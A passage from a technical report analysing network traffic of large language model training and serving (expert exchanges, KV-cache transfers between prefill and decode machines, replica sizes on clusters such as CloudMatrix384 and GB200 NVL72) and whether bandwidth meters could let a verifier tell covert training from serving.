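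Scher and Thiergart's estimate for Llama, 131 GB/s for a pod of 128 chips, also comes to about 1 GB/s per chip. Gradient traffic per chip is therefore similar in the two models, but DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic is more than ten times larger than its gradient traffic and also occurs during serving. This would make the gradient traffic hard to distinguish using only average data rates measured at the edge of a node.

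The expert exchange stays inside a complete unit. During training, the eight nodes that share one set of experts send out only pipeline activations and gradients, up to about 110 GB/s in total. In serving, a decode unit of 144 accelerators running at the benchmark's speed sends out about 400,000 tokens per second, which is less than 1 MB/s as text. The only large flow across its edge is the KV caches it receives from prefill, at 70 KB per prompt token.

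To use this boundary, a verifier would need pods that can hold the whole unit. Neither of DeepSeek's decode units fits into a pod of 128 chips. If an operator split the 144 accelerators evenly between two pods, about 5 MB would have to cross the pods' edges for each generated token, which would take about 40 seconds under a cap of 125 KB/s. The operator would have to rearrange the model to fit, at a cost that depends on the speed users expect.

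### What a more detailed meter could detect

Training and decode still differ in message size. To test the exchange under training conditions, Zhao and colleagues gave each accelerator 4,096 tokens at a time. With DeepSeek's routing, about half of those tokens go to any given node, so an accelerator would send about 15 MB to its partner in each of the seven other nodes. In decode, an accelerator may handle 32 to 256 tokens per step and spread them over 143 partners, so each partner receives only 13 to 100 KB per dispatch on average.

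With 256 tokens per step, a decode accelerator at the benchmark's speed takes part in roughly 1,260 exchanges per second, counting dispatch and combine separately. A training accelerator takes part in about 90 much larger ones. A counter that adds up bytes over a whole second would not show this difference, but a device that recorded individual messages could detect it.

But message size separates training only from decode. Li and colleagues put a typical prefill chunk at thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, so prefill messages can be as large as training messages. An operator could also make training messages smaller by processing fewer tokens at a time. That would waste some time on fixed delays, but a state that wants to hide a training run might accept the slowdown.

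The backward pass is hard to recognize here too, because its messages have the same sizes and formats as messages in the forward pass. It runs through the layers in reverse order, but byte counts would not reveal this because the 58 expert layers are all alike.

The gradient exchange happens once per step, here every 20 seconds, and the optimizer phase of the step takes about 0.3 seconds. This concentrated burst should be easier to recognize than a small addition to the average. It need not be a peak in the data rate, because the expert exchange can already drive the cards above 40 GB/s and the gradients could not go much higher. The pattern of the gradient traffic is more distinctive than its rate. Zhao and colleagues observe that data-parallel traffic lacks randomness, so several flows may crowd onto the same link, while the expert exchange spreads data over many destinations. A verifier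 would need measurements from the switches, or at least from many cards at once, to detect this difference.

### Hiding communication behind computation

If computation and communication took turns, the accelerators would be idle during each dispatch and combine, and the network would be idle during computation. To avoid this, engineers use dual-batch overlap. They split the batch in two, and the network carries the tokens of one half while the accelerators compute on the other. In prefill, for example, the attention and expert computation of one half overlaps with the dispatch and combine of the other.

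Zhao and colleagues use this method to calculate the fastest possible decode. They assume 32 tokens per accelerator in each half-batch, nine experts per token including the shared one, and about 7,000 numbers per activation. The dispatch and combine for one layer then take

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds.

If the computation is quick enough to run entirely during the communication, the two halves take 242 microseconds per layer. Over all 61 layers, including three that have no experts, this makes 14.8 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second for each user. In this ideal case the network card sends data continuously at 50 GB/s, so only bandwidth limits the speed of the service. Real systems are slower, partly because attention over long texts takes longer than the communication.

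Training overlaps computation and communication in a similar way. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one piece of data with the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other communicates. According to the technical report, this overlaps nearly all of the expert traffic with computation. Both training and serving are thus designed to keep the network and the processors busy at the same time. A heavily used serving cluster may not show the idle gaps that an observer might expect, although its traffic will still vary with demand.

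### The Berkeley network study

Choi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how fast a network serving DeepSeek-V3 requires. To find which network gives the most tokens per dollar, they modeled several that they could not measure. They studied only decode, which takes up most of the serving time.

They estimated communication time as T = α + mβ, where α is a fixed delay, *m* is the message size and β is the time per byte. They found α and β from measurements on groups of 4 to 32 H100s, with messages from 128 bytes to 16 GB. The fixed delay for an exchange between nodes is about 27 microseconds, which is a large share of the total time for small messages. They then measured each layer's computation time on a single accelerator and combined it with the communication estimates. The predictions differed by less than 10 percent from their own measurements on eight H100s,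 and by less than 8 percent from published results for the 96-accelerator deployment.

Choi and colleagues used the model to compare four kinds of network for clusters of 64 and 256 accelerators. In the modeled cases, users received a new token every 15, 40 or 100 milliseconds, and conversations averaged 512 or 4,096 tokens. Networks without switches, in which each accelerator connects directly to some of the others, gave 20.6 to 56.2 percent more throughput for the money than the large switched networks that the industry now builds. They conclude that operators buy more bandwidth than necessary.

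Their results on slow links matter more for a bandwidth cap. On short conversations, accelerators with 150 GB/s each served almost as many tokens as those with 450 GB/s once users accepted more than 60 milliseconds per token, because overlap could hide the communication. At 50 GB/s, the speed of the cards between DeepSeek's nodes, overlap could no longer hide it and the network was limiting the service, so a cap below 50 GB/s would reduce throughput further. Overlap also fails with small batches. Splitting a small batch in two nearly doubles the computing time, because each half has to read almost the same weights from memory as the full batch would.

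When Choi and colleagues enlarged the cluster from 64 to 256 accelerators, throughput per dollar fell for users who accepted 40 to 100 milliseconds per token, but rose substantially for some faster services. An operator could therefore keep DeepSeek-V3 within a pod of 128 chips and lose little throughput per dollar if users tolerated moderate speeds, but might lose much more on a fast service.

Choi and colleagues claim that serving sends more of its traffic between nodes than training does, but they offer no measurements. They cite a paper on a Huawei network, and their own model covers only decode, so it doesn't test the claim. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are consistent with the claim, but the difference is smaller than Choi and colleagues' wording suggests. Traffic within nodes often comes from tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided in training because of the H800's slow NVLink.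 That left mainly the expert exchange, in which each copy sent between nodes leads to at most two deliveries within the node on average.

They also report, citing LMSYS, that communication took up to 59 percent of the running time in the 96-accelerator deployment. They do not specify whether this figure refers to prefill or decode, or whether it includes communication that overlaps with computation. It is compatible with the estimate for decode, since sending 28 GB/s through a 50 GB/s card takes at least 56 percent of the time. The figure shows that communication could take up much of the serving time, but it is poor evidence of how much data was sent, because with small messages the fixed delays can take longer than the transfer.

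### DeepSeek's models of 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation of two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token. DeepSeek dropped the limit on how many nodes a token may visit and gave the first few layers experts as well. Without the limit, a training token in DeepSeek-V3 would have visited about 5.3 of the eight nodes on average instead of four, and traffic between nodes would have risen by almost a third. DeepSeek also combined the exchange and the expert computation into one program that performs them simultaneously, which reduces waiting time but not the number of bytes sent.

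The company then cut the traffic per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a model with 552 billion weights in its main network and only 40 layers. Most prompt tokens skip the upper 20 layers, which roughly halves their expert traffic in prefill. Li and colleagues give the size of each copy as 5,328 bytes in dispatch and 10,240 bytes in combine. Each token uses six experts, and if these are on six other accelerators, a decode token causes about 3.7 MB of traffic, compared with up to 10 MB for DeepSeek-V3.

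Faster serving can outweigh this saving. Li and colleagues describe a deployment that generates about 250 tokens per second for each user, with 64 users per accelerator. It uses speculative decoding, where a small predictor drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. With three drafts per user, each step processes 256 tokens per accelerator. Even if the model accepted every draft, it would need more than 60 steps per second to give each user 250 tokens per second. The exchange would then be about 60 GB/s per accelerator, twice the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 and more than an H800's network card can carry. Rejected drafts would increase the traffic further, because the model has to process them too.

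For prefill, the input speed can greatly overstate the traffic. AI agents repeatedly send the same long text with small additions, and the service can reuse the KV cache for the part it has already processed. *ISER-MoE* (2026) reports that about 95 percent of the cache could be reused in tests of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model on recorded coding tasks. If that means 95 percent of the prompt tokens, only one in twenty still causes expert traffic.

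The hardware in these tests affects the network traffic more than the model does. The service ran on 40 to 56 accelerators in a single rack of 72, with groups of eight for prefill and one group of 16 or 32 for decode. Traffic between the experts was constant, but none of it had to leave the rack.

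## Moonshot's Kimi service, which sends the KV cache from prefill to decode machines

Many operators now use two copies of a model for every request. One copy reads the prompt and sends its KV cache to the other, which generates the answer. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, the cache is about 150,000 times as large as the text it represents. If a verifier's meter encloses only one complete copy, both text and KV cache cross its boundary, even when all the expert traffic stays within one rack, as it did in the DeepSeek-V4 tests.

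Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has published detailed accounts of this method, called prefill–decode disaggregation. Its chatbot Kimi runs on a system named Mooncake. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment on thousands of nodes that processes more than 100 billion tokens a day. The paper's experiments used a stand-in model with the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, so the cache sizes it reports are Llama's, not those of Kimi's own model.

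### Why operators separate the two phases

Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so hardware that suits one phase suits the other badly. Running both on the same accelerators also delays users, because each decode step produces one new token for everyone in the batch, and a long prompt that arrives holds them all up. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay on a single H100 running a small Llama model. With 200 answers in progress, one new prompt of 1,024 tokens increased the time per token by 48 percent. Prompts of 32,000 tokens caused a three- to fourfold slowdown.

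An operator can reduce the delay with chunked prefill, which cuts the prompt into pieces and adds them to decode steps one at a time. Moonshot's engineers considered this but kept prefill and decode on separate machines. They found it hard to choose pieces that kept the processors busy and also let every user's next token arrive on time. They also wanted to spread long prompts over several nodes, which decode does not need. An earlier paper, *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds that chunking keeps the cache on the accelerator longer, which increases its memory use, measured as size multiplied by time.

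Qin and colleagues compared Mooncake with vLLM by replaying an hour of Kimi conversations on 16 nodes of eight A800 accelerators. When users needed a token every 100 milliseconds, Mooncake answered up to 498 percent more requests in time. At 300 milliseconds, the advantage fell to 59 percent. Some of this gain comes from Mooncake's shared store of old caches, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the phases. Still, the results suggest that separation helps most where users expect fast answers. Li, Liu and colleagues call separating the phases the standard architecture for serving and note that all the major serving programs support it.

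### One request's path through Mooncake

A scheduler called Conductor assigns each request to a prefill node and a decode node. For prefill, it estimates how long each node would take to return the first token, including time spent queuing and fetching stored data, and picks the fastest. It chooses the decode node based on current load. If no pair can meet the time limits, Conductor rejects the request immediately.

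Many prompts begin with text that the service has already processed, such as standard instructions or earlier turns of a conversation. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the service can reuse the cache of an identical beginning without changing the answer. Mooncake divides caches into blocks of 16 to 512 tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short code computed from the block and everything before it. Two prompts that share a hash are identical up to the end of that block. The prefill node can then copy the stored blocks, often from the main memory of another machine.

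Copying saves time only if it is faster than recalculating:

bytes in the stored cache ÷ loading speed < operations to recalculate it ⁄ arithmetic speed.

Reusing a stored KV cache is worthwhile only if loading it is faster than recalculating it, so faster accelerators need faster networks. Qin and colleagues calculate that, for the first 8,192 tokens of a prompt and a model like Llama-3-70B, a node of eight A800s has to load the cache at more than 6 GB/s and a node of eight H800s at 19 GB/s.

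Next, the prefill node processes the rest of the prompt. If more than about a thousand tokens remain, Mooncake can split them into chunks and pass these through several nodes as a pipeline, so one node works on the first chunk while another starts on the second. The pipeline needs far less traffic between nodes than tensor parallelism would, which leaves more of the network free for transferring caches.

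The transfer to the decode node starts before prefill ends. A layer's keys and values are final as soon as its attention computation is complete, so Mooncake sends them while the accelerators work on the next layer. The decode node collects them in its main memory. Once the whole cache has arrived, the node loads it onto its accelerators, adds the request to the next decode step and generates the answer using its own copy of the weights. The prefill node meanwhile processes other prompts.

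### The size of a cache

By Ganjihal's formula, Llama-3-70B stores about 328 KB per token, or 1.34 GB for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token and layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. The formula then needs only the number of layers, the length of the list, the tokens and the bytes per number:

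61 × 576 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 0.29 GB.

Ganjihal gives 0.27 GB, the same amount in binary gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many weights as Llama-3-70B, but its cache is less than a quarter as large. Cache size therefore cannot be inferred from model size.

Real prompts are often longer than 4,096 tokens. The Kimi conversations in the replay averaged 12,035 prompt tokens and 343 answer tokens. With Llama's dimensions, an average request would send 3.9 GB of KV cache from the prefill machines to the decode machines. At 17 bits per token, its answer would take up less than a kilobyte.

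At 128,000 tokens, Llama's cache reaches about 40 GB. Qin and colleagues sent this amount between two nodes at 87 GB/s over four network cards and at 190 GB/s over eight faster ones, taking less than half a second each time. A service may need much less bandwidth. When they simulated slower networks, the average wait for the first token stayed below two seconds as long as a node had more than 12.5 GB/s, but rose sharply below that. They recommend 12.5 GB/s as a minimum.

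### KV throughput

Whether a transfer strains the network depends on how quickly the prefill machines produce caches as well as on their size. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), an April paper from Moonshot and Tsinghua University, defines KV throughput for a prompt of a given length as

KV throughput = cache size ÷ prefill time.

A prefill machine that works without pause has to send out data at this rate, or finished caches pile up. The paper reports measurements for six open models, each running on eight H200s. Converted from gigabits to gigabytes per second, they are:

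| Model | Attention | 1K tokens | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Grouped-query in all layers | 0.62 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Grouped-query in all layers | 0.52 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Linear and grouped-query, 3:1 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Sliding-window and grouped-query, 5:1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Kimi Linear | Linear and latent, 3:1 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
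| Ring-2.5-1T | Linear and latent, 7:1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Grouped-query attention, which Llama-3-70B also uses, stores keys and values for every token but shares them among several attention heads. Sliding-window attention keeps them only for the most recent tokens, and linear attention replaces them with a summary of fixed size. Each of the four hybrid models in the table uses either sliding-window or linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest, so only a few layers have a cache that grows with the prompt.

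At 32,000 tokens, MiMo-V2-Flash produces one-thirteenth as much cache per second as MiniMax-M2.5, a model of similar size, and Qwen3.5-397B produces a quarter as much as Qwen3-235B. According to the paper, latent attention shrinks Ring-2.5-1T's cache about 4.5-fold and the hybrid design shrinks it about eightfold, or 36-fold together. Its low rate of cache production is probably also partly due to slow prefill, because a model with a trillion weights may take longer to process each prompt.

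Speeding up prefill without shrinking the cache raises KV throughput. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, can do this. It reduces computation, but the decode machine may still need the whole cache, so the paper rates its KV throughput as high.

Very long prompts have the opposite effect. The cache grows in proportion to prompt length, but the time for full attention grows with the square of that length, so the rate for MiniMax-M2.5 falls as prompts lengthen from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

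The paper rates latent attention as low in KV throughput, but a fast service can offset much of the reduction in traffic. A prefill node running at the speed of the public DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, 6,540 prompt tokens per second per accelerator, produces about 3.7 GB of cache per second, close to the rate of Qwen3-235B at 32,000 tokens. The benchmark processed many prompts at once, while the definition of KV throughput uses the time for a single request, so the paper's figures for short prompts may understate what a busy machine sends.

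### Prefill in another data center

A cluster that does only prefill sends out traffic equal to the KV throughput of one group of accelerators multiplied by the number of groups. With 512 H200s and prompts of 32,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 would need about 480 GB/s, so in practice prefill and decode have to be on the same fast network. Ring-2.5-1T would need about 21 GB/s, which a dedicated line to another data center could carry.

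Moonshot would like to run prefill on chips that are good at arithmetic and decode on chips with fast memory, but the two kinds are often in different buildings. In the paper's case study, a cluster of 32 H200s reads the long prompts and sends the caches over ordinary Ethernet to a cluster of 64 H20s, which have less computing power. The second cluster reads the short prompts and generates all the answers. The model is an internal hybrid with a trillion weights, and the connection between the clusters can carry about 12.5 GB/s.

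*Prefill-as-a-Service* recommends sending only long prompts to the remote cluster, because they produce less cache per second of computation. In the best configuration, the remote cluster takes prompts with more than 19,400 tokens whose cache is not already stored. These are about half of all requests and average 44,000 tokens. Sending their caches uses 1.6 GB/s, or 13 percent of the connection's capacity. Throughput is 54 percent higher than with 96 H20s, but only about 15 percent higher at equal cost.

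These results are partly calculated. Moonshot measured prefill times and cache sizes on real accelerators, then put them into a model of the whole system that assumes evenly spaced requests. The paper warns that real requests come in bursts. The case study is therefore good evidence that the average traffic would fit on the connection, but weaker evidence that the traffic would fit when a live service is busy. By September 2026, *Herschel* (2026), a paper on production inference, listed sharing prefill capacity across clusters as one architecture for serving models.

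Remote prefill increases the traffic that a meter would record at the outer edge of a data center. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to exchange little data with outside networks, so heavy traffic there would suggest serving. That expectation still holds for conventional training. But the 1.6 GB/s for remote prefill is far more than text requires, and it exceeds the 1.3 GB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimated for a pod that exchanges gradients 100 times less often than usual. A connection built for caches could therefore also carry some forms of distributed training.

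### What a meter would record

The transfers from prefill to decode machines are large and go mainly one way. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, the major serving programs have prefill machines produce caches and decode machines consume them, with no path back. A prefill machine receives text and sends out gigabytes of cache data. The volume depends on how many prompts arrive, how long they are and how much of each cache the decode machine already has. In a busy service, new requests reach the decode machines continuously, as vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) notes about a deployment on 24 accelerators.

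Conductor chooses machines separately for each request, so the pairs keep changing. Mooncake opens a connection between two network cards only when a request needs it, and closes old ones to limit how many are open. Qin and colleagues wrote their own transfer software partly because NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library, handles machines joining and leaving poorly. They also split each transfer into 16 KB slices, which may travel over different cards. A device that records individual messages would therefore detect many small ones, and a verifier would have to add up the bytes sent between two machines to recognize a bulk transfer.

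In a gradient exchange, by contrast, each copy of the model sends about as much data as it receives, the volume stays the same from step to step, and each copy normally exchanges data with the same other copies throughout the training run.

The direction of traffic could help a verifier tell prefill from training even when the total volume does not. At the rates in the table, a pod of 128 H200s doing only prefill for MiniMax-M2.5, with 32,000-token prompts, would send about 120 GB/s. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a pod in the Llama 3.1 405B training run sent 131 GB/s. A verifier who looked only at outgoing bytes could easily mistake one for the other. But the training pod also has to receive 131 GB/s of averaged gradients, while the prefill pod receives little apart from prompts.

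This difference depends on where the operator puts the machines. In tests on 16 nodes, Mooncake served the most requests with roughly equal numbers of prefill and decode nodes. If every pod contained both kinds of node and the scheduler paired them across the whole data center, each pod would send out about as much cache as it received. A state that was secretly training could point to such a layout to explain balanced traffic. To check that explanation, a verifier would need to know which machines run prefill and which run decode, or measure each machine separately.

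Reusing stored caches also moves data in directions other than from prefill to decode. In Mooncake, prefill nodes copy stored blocks from each other, and the most popular blocks end up on almost every prefill instance, so a prefill node may receive a good deal of cache data as well as send it. Operators could also load stored caches through the network cards of decode machines and send them from there to prefill machines.

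At the edge of a single node, expert traffic can hide the KV cache transfers. With DeepSeek-V3 at the benchmark's speed, each prefill accelerator would send about 0.46 GB/s of cache to the decode unit, compared with an estimated 19 to 24 GB/s to experts on other nodes. Expert traffic flows in both directions, so the extra 2 percent of outgoing traffic from the cache would be hard to detect. The transfers would be much easier to detect at the edge of the whole prefill unit, which expert traffic does not cross.

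Traffic can also shift between the two groups of machines. Moonshot's 2024 report describes a cluster of 20 machines in which the prefill machines were busy when the decode machines were quiet, and vice versa. The scheduler admitted requests when the decode machines had room, but those requests had to go through prefill first. By the time they reached decode, the scheduler was turning new requests away. Moonshot reduced the swings by predicting the load on the decode machines.

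### Coding agents and changing decode machines

At each turn, a coding agent adds a little text, such as the output of a program it ran, to a long history. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) cites a record of 4,300 coding sessions by 43 developers. Among the steps that fit within a Llama model's 128,000-token limit, the median context was 66,700 tokens, of which 1,100 were new.

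If the service has stored the earlier cache, prefill only has to process the new tokens, but the decode machine needs the cache for the full context. If that machine still has the earlier part from the last turn, it only has to receive the cache for the new tokens, which is about 0.36 GB for 1,100 tokens with Llama-3-70B's dimensions. If the scheduler moves the session to a different decode machine, the transfer includes the entire cache, about 22 GB.

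The short prefill leaves little time to send all this. Yoon and Yu put the median prefill for such a move at 176 milliseconds on four H100s. To finish within that time, each accelerator would have to send 28.6 GB/s, about 30 times the per-accelerator rate of MiniMax-M2.5 with a fresh 32,000-token prompt. That rate is also similar to the expert traffic estimated for DeepSeek-V3 in decode. However, the 28.6 GB/s applies only during one prefill, and the hourly average depends on how often sessions move.

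How often the full cache is sent depends on the scheduling policy. According to Yoon and Yu, Mooncake and DeepSeek choose the decode machine by load and send the full cache at every turn. In tests of another serving program, llm-d, about half of the cache data on the decode side came from prefill. Yoon and Yu's model predicts that 7.6 percent of turns will still need a full transfer if the scheduler tries to keep each session on one machine.

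They also use production data from the Chinese company Alibaba, citing *Model-as-a-Service in the Wild* (2026) by Zheng, Yang and colleagues as the source. The least busy decode instance in a group changed from one five-minute window to the next 42 percent of the time. A scheduler that always picked the least busy instance would therefore often change its target. The figure does not count actual transfers, and some schedulers use other factors besides load.

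Yoon and Yu analyzed a week of data from one application. They calculated the average transfer time and prefill time for each hour, and in the median hour the transfer took 1.10 times as long as prefill. Transfers can therefore take up a substantial part of a real service's time. These times don't give the data rate, because a slow or crowded network would lengthen the transfer without adding bytes.

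Li, Liu and colleagues propose avoiding these transfers after the first turn by having decode machines process the new text themselves. A long session might then need one cache transfer instead of dozens. In their test on one H100, processing 1,024 new tokens slowed other users by about 2 percent when the machine already held the earlier cache, and by 48 percent when the tokens were a fresh prompt. In two-turn conversations on four H100s, handling the second turn on the decode side cut the wait for its first token by 48 to 73 percent at some settings, and by less where prefill machines were plentiful.

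Yoon and Yu suggest a different remedy, a network of mirrors or similar devices that steer light directly from one machine to another. Earlier optical networks changed their connections for each training job or phase, but this one would change them for individual cache transfers. Because a mechanical switch takes up to 50 milliseconds to change, the scheduler would reserve the connection while prefill is still running and prefer decode machines that are already connected. In simulation, that preference kept 92 percent of consecutive agent requests on the same decode machine. Current systems commonly change which prefill and decode machines are paired, but a verifier could not rely on this as a permanent sign of serving.

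### Smaller caches and longer contexts

Model designers keep shrinking the cache. By Ganjihal's arithmetic, a 4,096-token prompt produces a cache of 0.15 GB in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.12 GB in Qwen3.5-397B, about a tenth of the size in Llama-3-70B. Operators can also halve a cache by storing each number in one byte instead of two. Further compression is less attractive inside a data center. Yoon and Yu cite research in which sending the raw cache was faster than compressing it once the network exceeded roughly 6 to 14 GB/s.

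Ganjihal argues that these savings will not reduce total traffic, because that traffic depends on how many requests run at once and how long their contexts are. Both can be very large. The median coding context that Yoon and Yu cite is more than five times as long as the average Kimi conversation. As for requests, *RTP-LLM* (2026) reports that Alibaba's serving system of that name processed hundreds of trillions of tokens a day as of September 2026, over a thousand times the figure for Kimi in early 2025. The two companies differ too much for this comparison to measure growth.

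For a verifier, however, the total matters less than the traffic across each meter. Operators handle more requests mainly by adding machines, each with its own network cards. If Kimi's 100 billion daily tokens had all been prompt tokens with Llama-sized caches, the whole service would have sent about 380 GB/s. Kimi had thousands of nodes, and spread evenly over just one thousand, that is less than 0.4 GB/s each. By comparison, a node in DeepSeek-V3's training run sent roughly 8 GB/s of gradients. The much higher rates in Moonshot's table apply to machines that only do prefill and always have work.

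Longer contexts can raise the traffic rate at each meter, depending on how long prefill takes. For a fresh prompt, prefill time grows along with the cache, so the rate levels off or falls. The rate rises steeply when stored data shortens prefill but the full cache still has to move, as when a coding agent switches decode machines.

Even when a session moves, a hybrid model would send much less data. Interpolating between Moonshot's measurements gives a cache of about 1.35 GB for the internal trillion-weight model at a context of 66,700 tokens. Processing the 1,100 new tokens would probably take at least the 0.44 seconds that eight H200s took to process a fresh prompt of 1,000 tokens. Each accelerator would then send at most about 0.4 GB/s, compared with 28.6 GB/s for Llama.

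## CloudMatrix384 and GB200 NVL72, and how many chips one model copy occupies

Expert traffic and KV caches pass through a meter only when they move between machines on opposite sides of it. How often that happens depends on how many accelerators each copy of the model occupies and how many the scale-up network connects. In an ordinary server, that network connects eight accelerators. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, it connects the 72 accelerators in a rack, and in Huawei's CloudMatrix384, it connects 384 across 16 racks.

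A replica needs enough accelerators to hold the model in memory, but operators often use many more, and the literature sometimes confuses the two numbers. For example, *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that DeepSeek-V3 "required at least 320 GPUs" for decode. DeepSeek initially chose that number, but it was not a minimum. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* describes a successor of about the same size running on two newer accelerators.

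### The minimum set by memory

The minimum is the size of the stored weights divided by the memory of one accelerator, rounded up. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an installation guide, covers a version of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion weights. The file with the weights takes up about 832 GiB, or 893 GB. That is only 0.56 bytes per weight, because the experts' weights use four bits each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory:

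893 GB ÷ 141 GB = 6.3,

so the weights need seven H200s. The guide uses all eight in a node, which leaves about 235 GB for the KV cache and working space. The cache has room for roughly 3.1 million tokens, or three conversations of the maximum length.

The same arithmetic gives very different results for other accelerators and number formats:

| Accelerator | Memory | Minimum with four-bit experts (893 GB) | Minimum at two bytes per weight (3.2 TB) |
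|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 12 | 40 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 7 | 23 |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 5 | 17 |
| NVIDIA B300 or Rubin | 288 GB | 4 | 12 |

These numbers cover the weights alone, and real deployments usually round up further so that the model divides evenly.

Some chips trade memory capacity for speed. According to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026), a Groq 3 LPU, which NVIDIA sells to speed up decode, has 0.5 GB of very fast memory, and a rack of 256 has 128 GB. Storing all of this model's weights on LPUs would take seven racks, but NVIDIA pairs LPUs with ordinary accelerators, so the LPUs don't have to hold the whole model.

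If a closed model's size is unpublished, the number of chips one copy occupies can only be estimated. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hypothetical model with 13 trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights would take up 6.5 TB and need at least 23 accelerators with 288 GB each. If today's closed models are no larger than that, their weights would fit in a third of a rack of 72 such accelerators.

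### Why operators use more than the minimum

A minimum-size replica can serve only a few users with long prompts at once. According to NVIDIA's guide, its layouts with 8 or 16 accelerators should handle four to ten coding requests at a time while giving each user at least 50 tokens per second. The median prompt in that test has 64,000 tokens. More accelerators leave more memory for caches, so the replica can process more requests together. They also make expert parallelism more efficient, as in DeepSeek's large decode units.

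Speed is another reason. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the 72-accelerator rack with B200 servers, which use accelerators of the same generation. In tests from May 2026, the rack delivered up to 4.4 times as many tokens per accelerator when each user received 125 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis attributes the rack's advantage between 75 and 200 tokens per second per user mainly to spreading the experts over the fast network.

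Large replicas also fail more often. Li, Wang and colleagues note that a single failed accelerator can halt the whole replica, and they cite one failure every 7.9 hours in a cluster of 1,024 accelerators. At that rate, a replica with 320 accelerators would fail about once a day, and one with eight about once every six weeks. Their recovery method cut the interruption from 83 seconds to 10 in a test on 80 accelerators, which makes large replicas more practical.

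### Documented deployments

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 48 nodes with eight Ascend 910 accelerators each. Twelve racks hold the nodes and four hold switches. The scale-up network, called UB, connects every accelerator to every other. Communicating between nodes rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay, so software can treat all 384 accelerators almost as one machine.

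Zuo and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, with 16 accelerators for each prefill copy and 160 for each decode copy. Huawei often gives the decode figure as 320, because each accelerator has two dies and the software assigns experts to dies. The company's commercial service uses smaller decode copies. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025) describes a typical production setup with four prefill copies of 16 accelerators and one decode copy of 64. This setup produces a token about every 35 milliseconds for each user, with prompts that average 13,000 tokens. The team also tested decode on 144 accelerators, and on all 384 with attention and experts on separate chips.

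*FastAFD* (2026) describes a GB200 NVL72 as 18 nodes with four accelerators each. A model copy often occupies much less than the full rack. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V3.2 NVFP4* places two prefill and two decode copies in a rack, each on eight accelerators. A team from Meta and NVIDIA, writing for vLLM, used prefill copies of two accelerators and a decode copy of eight, and still generated 10,100 tokens per second per accelerator. At the larger end, NVIDIA's *Example Workload* lists a configuration that appears to use four accelerators for each prefill copy and 64 for each decode copy.

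The newest hardware can hold some models on a single chip. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a test on Vera Rubin accelerators in which each accelerator ran its own copy of an open NVIDIA model. Seven copies did prefill and four did decode, which gave 10 percent more output per accelerator than having every copy do both. The only bulk traffic between accelerators was the KV cache.

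| Hardware | Model | Accelerators per prefill copy | Accelerators per decode copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 nodes of eight, DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 32 | 144 |
| H200 nodes of eight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 8 |
| CloudMatrix384, production | Large expert models | 16 | 64 |
| CloudMatrix384, test | DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 160 |
| GB200 rack, installation guide | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 8 |
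| GB200 rack, test | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 2 | 8 |
| GB300 racks, reference design | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 64 |
| Vera Rubin, test | Nemotron 3.5 Super | 1 | 1 |

LMSYS, like DeepSeek, used wide expert parallelism on ordinary nodes, in a public benchmark on 96 H100s. But these examples are mostly tests and vendors' recommendations, and they are heavily weighted toward DeepSeek's models. They therefore show which sizes work, but are much weaker evidence of which sizes are common.

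### Tensor parallelism across nodes

Expert parallelism produces the largest replicas in the table. Models without experts can also spread over several nodes through tensor parallelism, but they lose more time to communication. According to *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026), each of a layer's two all-reduces handles 2*bh* bytes in a decode step, where *b* is the number of requests and *h* is the hidden dimension. Prefill multiplies this by the number of prompt tokens per request.

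With *N* nodes of *G* accelerators each, an all-reduce of *M* bytes around a single ring takes about

2(NG − 1)α + 2 × (NG − 1)/(NG) × M/β,

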